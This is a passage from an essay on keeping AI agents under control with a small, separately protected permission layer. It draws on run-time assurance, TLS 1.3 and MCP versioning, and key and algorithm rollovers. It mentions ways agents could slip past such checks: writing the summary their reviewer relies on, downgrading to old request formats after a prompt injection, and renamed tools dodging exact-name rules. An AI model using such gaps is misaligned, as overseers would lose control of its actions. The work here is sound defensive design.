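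A shutdown system is much smaller than a control system because it compares measurements with limits and has one main response. It doesn't have to evaluate every command from the control computer. Wassyng and colleagues put Darlington's safety software at tens of thousands of lines and its control software at hundreds of thousands. They argue that the difference in difficulty is even greater, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with size. They also distinguish this separation of safety and control from ordinary division into modules, which simplifies the individual parts but complicates the interactions between them. The safety and control systems avoid this problem because they hardly interact.

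The separation has to withstand commercial pressure. Wassyng and colleagues reported that manufacturers, not regulators, were pressing to relax or remove it. The Canadian regulator's general rule also leaves some room for judgement, because CNSC's *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2* requires successive levels of defence to be independent "to the extent practicable".

### Neural networks in control

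Engineers now use the same approach, under the name run-time assurance, for neural networks that they cannot verify. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes how to do this, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. The designer surrounds that function with an input manager that validates data, a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. If the aircraft still leaves its predefined bounds, this counts as a failure of the whole arrangement.

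The protection applies only within a defined coverage:

*D* = (*D*RF₁ ∪ *D*RF₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*D*M₁ ∪ *D*M₂ ∪ …)

Each *D*RF is the set of operating points at which a particular recovery function works, and each *D*M is the set at which a particular monitor detects misbehaviour. Every operating point must fall within at least one set of each kind. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, designers must close any gap with new monitors and recovery functions or forbid operation there. The core must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires. In return, ASTM allows upgrades to the complex function after certification, with as little new certification work as possible.

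In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot. A ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16s, leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

The core needs protection from the software it supervises. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a neural network under Linux and puts the monitor and simple controller in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart, prevents an attacker who takes over Linux from reaching the monitor and controller. The simple controller can also step in when the network's output arrives late.

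Jäger and colleagues tested how well a mathematical guarantee held on a real delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 m of its path. They analysed two simple steering controllers in advance, using about 100 minutes of computation for each, and stored the regions from which each could recover. They then sabotaged the main controller, for example by reversing its steering, and measured how far the robot strayed. The decision logic ran every 0.05 seconds and predicted the robot's state between 1 and 15 steps ahead.

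| Steps predicted | Simulation matching the model | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The figures are the largest deviations in each set of tests, which used random paths (first column) or circular paths (the other two). In the simulation that matched the model, looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same check allowed a deviation of more than 11 m, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. Looking 10 steps ahead left three violations in 129 interventions, all when the system could switch between the two simple controllers. Looking 15 steps ahead left no violations in 70 interventions.

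Jäger and colleagues found the margin by experiment, so the proof alone didn't make the robot safe. A longer prediction also makes the simple controller intervene earlier, which leaves the main controller less freedom.

They then trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive. With 12 steps of prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track. Excluding the start and end of the route, the simple controllers intervened three times in total, for about a second at most. Three runs with a fairly competent network are a mild test, and we learn more from the deliberate sabotage. The decision logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the 50 milliseconds available.

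The US Air Force has flown AI software on a modified fighter jet, the X-62A. During early AI work that led to mock dogfights, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that AI software flew 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. A parallel experiment evaluated updated constraints for keeping autonomous systems within limits set by their operators, so the safety limits in this programme were changing along with the software they restrict.

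### What an AI agent would fall back on

The cart is easy to protect because two numbers describe its state, we can predict from physics what each command will do, and standing still is safe. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw observed that Simplex had been difficult to use because it wasn't clear what kinds of problems it solves. Crenshaw's test cars stopped when their location was uncertain.

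Some work by AI agents has similar properties. If an agent sorts records or writes a formal proof, a quick check can reject a bad result. Refusing a payment is usually safe, at least for a day or two. Sha gives the medical example of a pump that lets patients give themselves potentially lethal painkillers. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does.

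With an email, by contrast, a program can check the address, but it cannot reliably tell whether the text reveals a trade secret or makes a promise the firm can't keep. Once the recipient has read the email, no simple controller can restore the earlier state.

Merging code into a live product is also hard to make safe. Tests catch only some faults, and restoring the old code doesn't bring back customer records that the new code deleted. Even stopping the agent can do harm, for instance if it is halfway through moving a database and neither copy works.

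It's also unclear what should take over. A designer could hand the task to an older, simpler language model, much as Boeing kept the 747's control laws, but long service wouldn't establish the region from which that model can recover. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, so a manager could fill that role for an agent. However, the standard also requires the recovery function's output to be available at the moment of selection, so the manager would have to be awake and ready to respond.

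One reply is that designers can make many actions reversible or delay them. For systems that move between distinct states, Sha and colleagues define the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and an accident. A child-proof cap adds one such state, because someone has to push it down before it will turn. An agent that can send email immediately has a margin of zero. Holding each message in an outbox for half an hour raises the margin to one, and also requiring approval raises it to two. Similarly, a firm can schedule payments for the next day or release new code to 1% of customers first, and an agent that edits itself can keep an earlier version to return to.

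A delay allows recovery only if someone or something notices the mistake in time. If nobody reads the outbox, the harmful email still goes out half an hour later. The monitor also needs information that the agent cannot manipulate. The cart's controller can't move the wall, but an AI agent may write the summary that its reviewer relies on. Delay can also do harm, for example by holding up the repair of a security hole that attackers are already using.

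Under the coverage rule in Nagarajan and colleagues, the firm would have to forbid each kind of action unless it could name a monitor that can detect a mistake and a recovery that still works by the time the mistake is detected. The firm could let the agent schedule payments if an independent program checked them overnight and could cancel them, but it could not let the agent delete the only backup of the firm's accounts.

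## Internet protocols that could no longer be changed

In the factories that Sha and colleagues had in mind, one organisation controlled the software on both sides of an interface, but no single organisation does on the internet. A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules, and thousands of companies build programs and devices that depend on it. Engineers have often been unable to change such an interface, even when its designers had prepared for change.

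Designers prepare by including extension points, places in a message where later versions can put something new. A version number is a simple example. It can stop working in four steps:

1. The specification says that the number may change, and that a program receiving an unfamiliar number should answer with the newest version it knows.
2. For years, every message carries the same number.
3. Some programmers write software that accepts only that number. They test it against the traffic they see, so they notice nothing wrong.
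4. Someone sends the next number, and the faulty software drops the connection.

Some of this software runs in middleboxes, which are firewalls, proxies and other devices that read or alter traffic between two computers. The people at either end may not know that a middlebox is there, and usually can't repair it if they do.

### How TLS 1.3 came to look like TLS 1.2

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Until version 1.3, the browser first sent the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version they both supported. When browser makers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers disconnected instead of replying. According to Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, the browser makers didn't want to break those websites, and the servers were still failing after a year, so most browsers began to retry failed connections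 with older and older versions.

This made the faulty servers work, but an attacker on the network could fake the failures. The browser would then fall back to SSLv3, the predecessor of TLS, even if the server supported TLS 1.2. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals information encrypted with SSLv3. Very few connections would normally have used SSLv3, but the retries exposed most of the web. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016. According to the slides *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, people had known and documented the underlying fault since at least 2003.

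The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server operators had learned from this. But when researchers scanned the internet using the new version number, many measurements found that over 3% of servers failed. David Benjamin, who works on Chrome, proposed permanently leaving the old version field at TLS 1.2 and listing the real versions in a new extension, a kind of field that most servers ignored if they didn't recognise it. This solved the problem with servers.

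In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and many more connections failed than the developers had expected. This time middleboxes caused the failures. TLS 1.3 had dropped several fields that no longer did anything useful, and some middleboxes broke connections that lacked them. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, saw failures rise from 1.7% to 7.7% and abandoned the trial.

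Several companies, with different users and test methods, then measured the problem. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reported added failures of about 3.4% for Chrome, 1.5% for Firefox and almost none for Facebook. Browser makers could have brought back the retries, but they instead made TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2 by restoring the missing fields without giving them any function. Rescorla called the changes annoying but superficial, since they did not affect the cryptography.

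The most careful test used Firefox. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes how about 161,000 browsers tried to fetch the same small file from Gmail with each version of TLS. Each browser made five attempts per version, in shuffled order, and a version counted as failing only if all five attempts failed. In a later experiment by Rescorla, about 37,000 browsers connected to Facebook.

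| Test (all 2017) | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, undisguised | TLS 1.3, disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chrome, first trial | 1.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Chrome, later trial | 1.4% | – | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Firefox to Facebook | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Each figure is the share of connections that failed or, in the Firefox tests, the share of browsers that failed. The differences in the last row are not statistically significant, but the Gmail test showed a clear increase in failures only for the undisguised version.

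In December 2017 Chrome enabled the disguised version of TLS 1.3 for 95% of the users who had updated to its latest release. Benjamin (2017) reported in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* that a few products still broke. Some Canon printers already used extension number 40 for an experimental feature, and TLS 1.3 used the same number for something essential. One type of Cisco firewall rewrote the browser's opening message but passed on extensions it didn't understand, including the offer of TLS 1.3, so a server could accept TLS 1.3 even though the firewall couldn't handle it.

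Faulty middleboxes also delayed a security feature. TLS 1.3 lets a browser detect when someone has forced a connection down to an older version, but some proxies copied the values the browser checks into older connections, which would have caused false alarms. Chromium therefore planned to turn on the protection in Chrome 72 only for certificates from public authorities, which these proxies can't use. Full protection had to wait until companies updated their proxies.

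TLS 1.3 is still, in a sense, a success for a fixed interface. Its designers completely changed the cryptography while keeping the outward appearance that old devices expected. Doing so delayed the protocol by more than a year and left it with several useless fields and a version number that can probably never change again.

### What middleboxes did to TCP

TCP, the protocol underneath most web traffic, splits data into numbered packets and resends any that get lost. It can be extended through options, which are labelled fields that a computer should ignore if it doesn't recognise them. All the options in common use in 2011 dated from 1996 or earlier, before almost all of the middleboxes then in service. Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011) examined whether a new option would still get through in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*

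Volunteers ran a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries, including homes, cafés, universities and mobile networks. The program sent unusual packets to the researchers' server, which sent back copies of the headers it had received. The researchers compared these with the originals to see whether and how the headers had changed on the way. They repeated the tests on three ports, the numbers that tell a computer which service a packet is for.

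| | Web (port 80) | Encrypted web (port 443) | Unassigned (port 34343) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unknown option removed from opening packets | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Packet numbers rewritten | 18% | 10% | 7% |

At least a quarter of the paths interfered with TCP in some way beyond basic firewalling, but no path dropped the connection because of an unknown option in the opening packets. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, as long as both computers agreed on the new feature at the start and could work without it if a middlebox removed the option.

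Some of the interference was meant to improve security. Many computers used to choose predictable starting numbers for their packets, which helped attackers insert false packets, so firewall makers designed their products to replace the numbers with random ones. As a result, a new option could no longer safely refer to a packet by its number. The designers of Multipath TCP, which lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile network at once, had to count from the start of the connection instead.

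Multipath TCP can fall back to ordinary TCP when something goes wrong. TcpCrypt, a proposal to encrypt TCP traffic, can fall back only before encryption starts, because after that applications may rely on the protection. Similarly, if a new check in a permission layer doesn't work with an old tool, the layer shouldn't silently skip the check to stay compatible.

The volunteers came mainly from the internet standards community and related research projects, and 41 of the 142 networks were in Japan, so the percentages don't describe the internet as a whole. The tests also mostly covered short exchanges. Paasch reports in *Lessons learned*, from later deployments at Apple, that some middleboxes break a connection only long after it has opened.

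### Keeping a mechanism usable

In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), Thomson and Pauly (2021) argue from cases like these that even a well-designed mechanism stays usable only if it is actively used. The first people to implement a protocol concentrate on making it work at all, so they may mishandle values that will only be used later. Such a mistake has no consequences until those values arrive, and by then it may be widespread. RFC 9170 represents the consensus of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term development of internet standards.

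Every email message depends on a list of named fields, and people regularly invent new ones, so mail software has to ignore names it doesn't know. New fields therefore cause little trouble, even though the design has shortcomings. The first internet address format reserved a sixteenth of all possible addresses for future use, but nobody has managed to bring them into use. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses, had room for new types of record, but introducing one took years, so the designers of an email security scheme put their data into the existing free-text record instead.

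Thomson and Pauly include one counterexample, an unused mechanism that worked when it was needed. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required programs to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. Old programs did so when new versions arrived, and deployment probably succeeded because the rule was so clear and simple. Their evidence is also a collection of cases, mostly from protocols with few participants, so it can't show how often unused mechanisms fail.

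They recommend several ways to keep protocols changeable:

- **Meaningless values.** In TLS, a browser offers a list of options and the server picks one. With a technique called GREASE, the browser adds a random value from a set that will never have a meaning. Correct software ignores it, while faulty software fails early enough for its makers to notice.
- **Few extension points.** A single mechanism that everyone uses stays in better condition than several specialised ones. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has some extension points that may no longer work because almost nobody uses them. Sullivan quotes the cryptographer Adam Langley's advice to "have one joint and keep it well oiled".
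- **Written invariants.** The designers state which properties will stay the same in every version, so that everyone knows the rest may change. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, has a separate document for this. It fixes little more than the location of the version number and connection identifiers in a packet.
- **Encryption.** QUIC also hides most of its details from middleboxes and prevents them from altering packets. Their makers cannot come to depend on what they can't read.
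- **Flag days.** Many DNS servers mishandled an extension mechanism called EDNS, so other software learned to switch it off for them. In 2019 several organisations removed this workaround on an agreed date. It restored the mechanism, but required enormous coordination and made a small number of servers and names unreachable for most people.

GREASE exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism. It tests whether a server can ignore a new value, but not whether it could use one. It also can't test the old TLS method of choosing the highest shared version, because a false version number higher than the real one would be an actual offer to use that version. The Canon printers could have passed a GREASE test, since they failed on the number 40 and not on unknown numbers in general. The technique also breaks some connections, and someone has to accept those failures.

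Encryption excludes only outsiders, but Thomson and Pauly say that authorised participants cause most of the problems. Written invariants help only if people respect them. All these remedies also assume that nobody is trying to prevent change. Thomson and Pauly exclude cases where a firewall or similar device deliberately blocks anything it doesn't recognise.

### A permission layer as a middlebox

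That exclusion matters here because a permission layer deliberately blocks things. It acts as a middlebox between an agent and its tools, and can make the systems around it hard to change.

Ignoring unknown fields works for email but would be dangerous in a permission layer. Suppose the firm's accounting tool starts adding a field that marks a payment as a draft, to be released only after a manager has read it. A permission layer that ignored the field would send the money at once. The layer should instead refuse the request, following the principle of fail-safe defaults, and reply with a list of the formats it accepts. The firm could adapt GREASE to test this by occasionally sending a request with a meaningless field. The test would confirm that the permission layer refuses the request cleanly and continues to work.

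The small fixed part of the interface could then be like QUIC's invariants. For example, every request might begin with a version number and the name of an action, and every reply might include whether the core allowed that action. The rest of each message could change with the tools, and the firm could rewrite the core, while these fields stayed the same. But the history of TLS suggests that the version number will work only if the firm sometimes changes it.

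The same is true of the firm's process for updating the core. Suppose the firm installs the permission layer in 2026 and leaves it alone until a serious flaw appears in 2031. It may then discover that the only person authorised to approve an update has left, or that half its tools stop when the core restarts. Installing a harmless update every few months would reveal such problems while there is time to fix them. Like GREASE, this would be only a partial rehearsal, because an update that changes nothing tests the installation but not whether the tools can handle a new requirement.

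Regular updates also give attackers and careless engineers more opportunities to do damage, and each update has to pass the gate. Thomson and Pauly give no general figure for how often updates are needed, because a rate that protects one protocol may be too slow for another. A sensible compromise might be to rehearse the update path often but change the rules and interface only when there is a reason.

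Old versions need an end date too. If the firm starts requiring the name of the employee who ordered the goods but still accepts the old format, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection can avoid the new check by using the old format, a downgrade like the one that made POODLE possible. The firm can set its own flag day if it controls all its tools. If outside vendors supply them, it has less control over when everyone switches, as on the internet.

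### Versions of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents already reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It defines how a client, usually part of an agent's harness, finds and calls the tools that a server offers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that MCP development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. A permission core that checks tool calls may have to read MCP messages, though MCP is not itself a permission core.

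Each version of the Model Context Protocol takes its name from the date of the last incompatible change, according to the protocol's site. The interface has changed often, with at least five versions between November 2024 and July 2026. The largest revision, on 28 July 2026, removed the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version and began a session. Sessions tied a client to one copy of a server, which made it harder to spread work over several machines.

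Every request now includes its protocol version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026). If the server doesn't support that version, it must return an error listing the ones it does, and the client can try again. A client that supports only the old opening cannot work with a server that supports only the new one, and has "no fall-forward mechanism". Either side can avoid this by supporting both.

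When the Model Context Protocol's maintainers announced the release candidate, they said they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm and introduced three measures to avoid them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A feature normally stays for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal, though an expedited procedure can shorten this to ninety days. Changes to the standard need a matching test before they become final. New features can start as optional extensions with their own version numbers, which *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) presents as a way to experiment while keeping the core protocol stable.

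Tasks, a feature for long-running work, made the need for extensions clear. The maintainers added it to the core protocol as an experiment in November 2025, and experience with it led to a redesign. When they moved it into an extension in July, everyone who had built on the first version had to migrate. This supports the proposal's advice to try out new abilities outside the core.

Adoption of the new version has been slow. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 servers at random from MCP's official registry and sent each an old-style and a new-style request in late October and again in late November. In October, they could tell which version 626 of the servers supported, and 79.7% of those answered only the old request. In November, the share was 72.9% of 549 servers. It fell partly because some old servers had become unreachable.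 Of the 422 servers that answered only the old request in October and whose version could still be determined in November, 27 had added support for the new version, 16 of them under a single domain.

These figures count servers, not how much people use them, and some servers may offer the new version only after a login. Slow adoption is also not the same as ossification, especially after four months. The main development kits still support old connections, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub noted that most server authors therefore don't need to change anything. That prevents disruption but also removes a reason to upgrade. Clients have lagged too. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem (2025)* found in August 2025 that only 95 of 341 clients supported the recommended method of connecting to remote servers.

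Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for TypeScript programmers, gives more direct evidence of ossification. Some old servers that run on the user's own computer shut down if the first message isn't the one they expect, and others never reply. The development kit therefore starts a second, disposable copy of the server and sends it a new-style request to test how it responds. Some remote servers also have lists of permitted headers that predate the new headers, so requests from a browser fail. As with TLS, the first unfamiliar message exposed programmers' assumptions. The kit uses the new version of the protocol only if a programmer turns it on.

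It does avoid part of the mistake that led to POODLE. When a remote server times out, reports an internal fault or requires a login, the client reports an error instead of treating the server as an old one. Programmers can also enable the new authorisation checks for old versions of the protocol.

It is uncertain whether the new way of choosing a version will last. Every request depends on it, which Thomson and Pauly would welcome, but they warn that software can fail on new values if the old ones stay the same for long. Only one version of the new kind exists so far, so nobody has used the mechanism to move to a second. If the maintainers succeed in making incompatible changes rare, programmers may again treat the current value as permanent.

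Language models might reduce some of this problem. API Evangelist (2026) discusses a reader's suggestion that changes to MCP interfaces may not break anything, because an agent can reason about a changed tool much as a person copes with a redesigned website. An agent may well cope if a tool called "delete_file" becomes "remove_file", but ordinary programs handle the connection, and a permission layer usually matches exact names. If the firm's rules forbid "delete_file" and allow everything else, the agent can delete the file under the new name without triggering the rule.

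## Replacing the keys and algorithms that trusted systems depend on

Even a permission layer with no mistakes can let an attacker through, because it relies on cryptography. Suppose the firm's layer releases a payment above 5,000 euros only if the request has a manager's digital signature. The manager signs with a secret key, and the layer checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the secret key, or finds a mathematical way to forge signatures, can approve any payment. A proof of correctness wouldn't prevent this, because the program would still do what its specification requires. Access capabilities have a similar weakness. A kernel can protect tokens inside one computer, but tokens sent between computers usually depend on a signature or a secret code.

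The need to replace failed keys and algorithms is the strongest practical case against a core that nobody can change. A new key normally affects only the core's rules, since the key is data that the code reads, but a new algorithm changes the code and often the interface too. For example, a signature made with P-256, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves, takes up 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA, one of the algorithms meant to replace it, takes up at least 2,420. If the firm's approval messages have room for only a 64-byte signature, every tool that sends them has to change.

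### The key at the root of the domain name system

DNSSEC, the security extension of the domain name system, adds signatures to the system's answers so that resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, can detect forgeries. Signatures from the root of the system authenticate the keys of .com, and signatures from .com authenticate the keys of example.com. No higher key authenticates the one at the top, the root key signing key, so resolvers hold a copy of its public half as their "trust anchor", as IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains.

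Replacing this key takes four steps, which Japan's domain registry lists in JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026):

1. The operators generate a new key.
2. They publish it in the root zone, signed by the current key. A resolver that sees it there for long enough adds it to the keys it trusts.
3. They start signing with the new key.
4. They revoke the old one.

A resolver that missed the second step can't verify anything after the third. It rejects every answer as a possible forgery, so its users can't look up names.

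ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, planned to replace the original key, in use since 2010, in 2017 but did not do so until October 2018. According to *Root Zone KSK Roll What Happened and Why It Matters*, the delay followed unexpected data from resolvers, many of which appeared to trust only the old key. This fault is easy to overlook because a resolver that cannot write to the file where it should store the new key, for example, may work normally until the old key is gone.

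The second replacement left much more time. The operators generated the new key in April 2024 and plan to delete the old one in April 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. They published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before its first use. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, Wessels and Arends, who were both involved, call the work largely invisible to the public. The operators switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, according to JPRS, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The operators will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

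These two changes, neither of them an emergency, show that people can replace a trust anchor used worldwide if they have enough time to prepare. A slide in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), from the network operators' conference SANOG, reads "Planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement". Resolvers accept the new key because the old one signed it, so the method works only while the old key is sound. If someone had stolen the old key, resolvers would have needed another way to get the new one. IANA mentions ordinary software updates, but those are signed too, and a mathematical discovery that broke the old key might also break their signatures.

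Both replacements also exchanged one RSA key for another. RSA is an older algorithm that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes, and a general break would defeat the new key as easily as the old one. Changing the algorithm is a separate project that had only reached public consultation by early 2026. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

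### The Secure Boot certificates of 2011

Secure Boot protects the moment when a PC starts. The PC's firmware, its built-in software, runs first and refuses to start an operating system unless it finds an acceptable signature. To decide what is acceptable, it keeps four records:

- a platform key, which belongs to the PC's manufacturer
- a list of keys whose owners may change the two lists below
- a list of certificates whose owners may sign start-up software
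- a list of banned programs and certificates

The chain of questions about O'Hara also applies to PC hardware, because whoever holds the platform key can choose who else may decide what the PC will run.

For more than a decade, PCs came with Microsoft certificates issued in 2011. The certificate that let Microsoft change the lists expired in June 2026, as did the one for other companies' start-up software, including most versions of Linux. The certificate for Windows' own start-up program expired that October.

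Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023 and could add the new start-up certificates itself, because its 2011 key still authorised changes to the list of trusted certificates. To replace the 2011 key, it needed each manufacturer to sign the new key with the manufacturer's own platform key. Microsoft could then distribute the signed replacement through Windows Update. Some PCs needed new firmware first, and Linux distributors needed new signatures for their start-up programs. If a PC's manufacturer had disappeared or lost its platform key, the owner might have to enter the certificates by hand.

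Microsoft said that PCs without the new certificates would still start and install ordinary Windows updates, since firmware generally ignores the expiry date. But Microsoft can't use expired certificates to sign new software, so those PCs miss later fixes to the start-up program and additions to the list of banned programs. The BlackLotus malware, which researchers described in 2023, got past Secure Boot by loading an old Windows start-up program that had a known fault but still had a valid Microsoft signature. Banning the old program prevents that kind of attack, but a PC that can't receive the new list remains exposed.

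A resolver without the new root key stops working, so someone soon repairs it. A PC without the new certificates seems to work normally, so its owner may never learn that it has lost some protection. If the firm's permission layer stops when a key expires, payments are safer, but the whole business could halt. The firm could reduce that risk by having the layer warn its engineers months before a key expires.

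### What AI models found in late 2026

Unlike an expiry date, a mathematical discovery that weakens an algorithm can't be known in advance. RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms depend on problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published post-quantum replacements, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. They include ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. Both rely on the apparent difficulty of finding certain short distances in structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

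In late 2026 AI models produced two unrelated sets of results that bear on this migration.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had counted on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA but expected it to improve. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the work and said it remained confident in its standards. *Anthropic research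 does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for codes and signals intelligence, announced that AI companies had disclosed the other findings, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement, which said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program will not remove them.

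| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Structured lattices | Unnamed algorithms in current use |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | Not broken | Not affected |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Methods published | Yes | No |
| Immediate threat to the public | No | No |

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA that much online finance uses.

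People have tried to infer the rest from official advice, which is risky. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several common encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that none of these had been approved for such networks, and that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. The announcement followed a week of rumours about elliptic curves, but Johnson notes in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (2026) that Google did not explain why it chose P-256.

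Timetables for the migration changed faster than the public evidence did. A June 2026 executive order had given US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. NIST now plans to retire older algorithms sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The NCSC also called for urgent action but pointed to its existing timelines.

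Encryption and signatures are both urgent to replace, but for different reasons. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. A signature forged in the future can't approve a past payment, but a device that accepts only one signature algorithm becomes vulnerable on the day someone learns to forge it, and stays vulnerable. This is the most worrying failure for a design with an unchangeable core. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which all later checks depend on, because they may be impossible to update after purchase. In that case, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

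### The price of being able to switch

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace algorithms without rebuilding the system. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) adds that security and operations should continue during the change. Agility depends on hardware as well as software settings. The NSA asks buyers to make sure that devices have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, since newer algorithms can need more capacity, as ML-DSA does for its longer signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats agility, rather than confidence in any one algorithm, as the measure of readiness.

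Past attacks support that view. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that newly discovered flaws had eliminated at least one algorithm in every round of its evaluation. NIST therefore supports several algorithms. One of them, SLH-DSA, makes signatures without lattices, so a better lattice attack would not break it.

Without agility, old algorithms remain in use for decades. The encryption standard AES appeared in 2001, but its predecessor, Triple DES, wasn't fully phased out until 2024. AppViewX's *NIST Releases New Report on Crypto-Agility* repeats this example from NIST. AppViewX sells certificate management tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but the dates are not in dispute.

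Agility also makes a core larger. Every algorithm it supports is more code that someone has to check, which conflicts with the aim of a small TCB. If two computers can use several algorithms, they also have to agree on one, and an attacker may interfere with that negotiation. POODLE relied on browsers' retries, but Logjam, an attack published in 2015, did not need them:

1. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports.
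2. An attacker on the network replaces the list with a request for "export-grade" encryption, which US rules of the 1990s had deliberately kept weak.
3. A server that still supports this method replies with a weak 512-bit key exchange. The attacker edits the reply so that the browser takes it for a normal one.
4. Before the connection opens, both sides compare a summary of the messages they have exchanged. This should reveal the tampering, but by now the attacker has broken the weak exchange and can forge the summary.

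The browser and server would not have agreed on the weak method without the attacker's interference. It was still available because operators had kept it for old customers long after the export rules ended. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the negotiation messages, so an attacker can't change the choice unnoticed without forging that signature.

In the post-quantum migration, too, adding ML-DSA to the firm's permission layer gives little protection until the layer stops accepting the old signatures. Google has set a date to stop accepting P-256 signatures.

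Another approach avoids negotiation by fixing a complete set of algorithms and replacing the set as a whole. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, uses one fixed set of methods for agreeing on keys, encrypting data and checking that nobody has altered it. An attacker can't push the two ends towards a weaker method because they have no alternatives, and the program is short enough for one person to review. But if any method in the set fails, everyone has to install a new version. During the change, upgraded computers must either refuse to connect to those that haven't upgraded or support both versions, which again gives an attacker a choice to manipulate. That choice is only between two complete sets, though, which is much easier to check than dozens of combinations.

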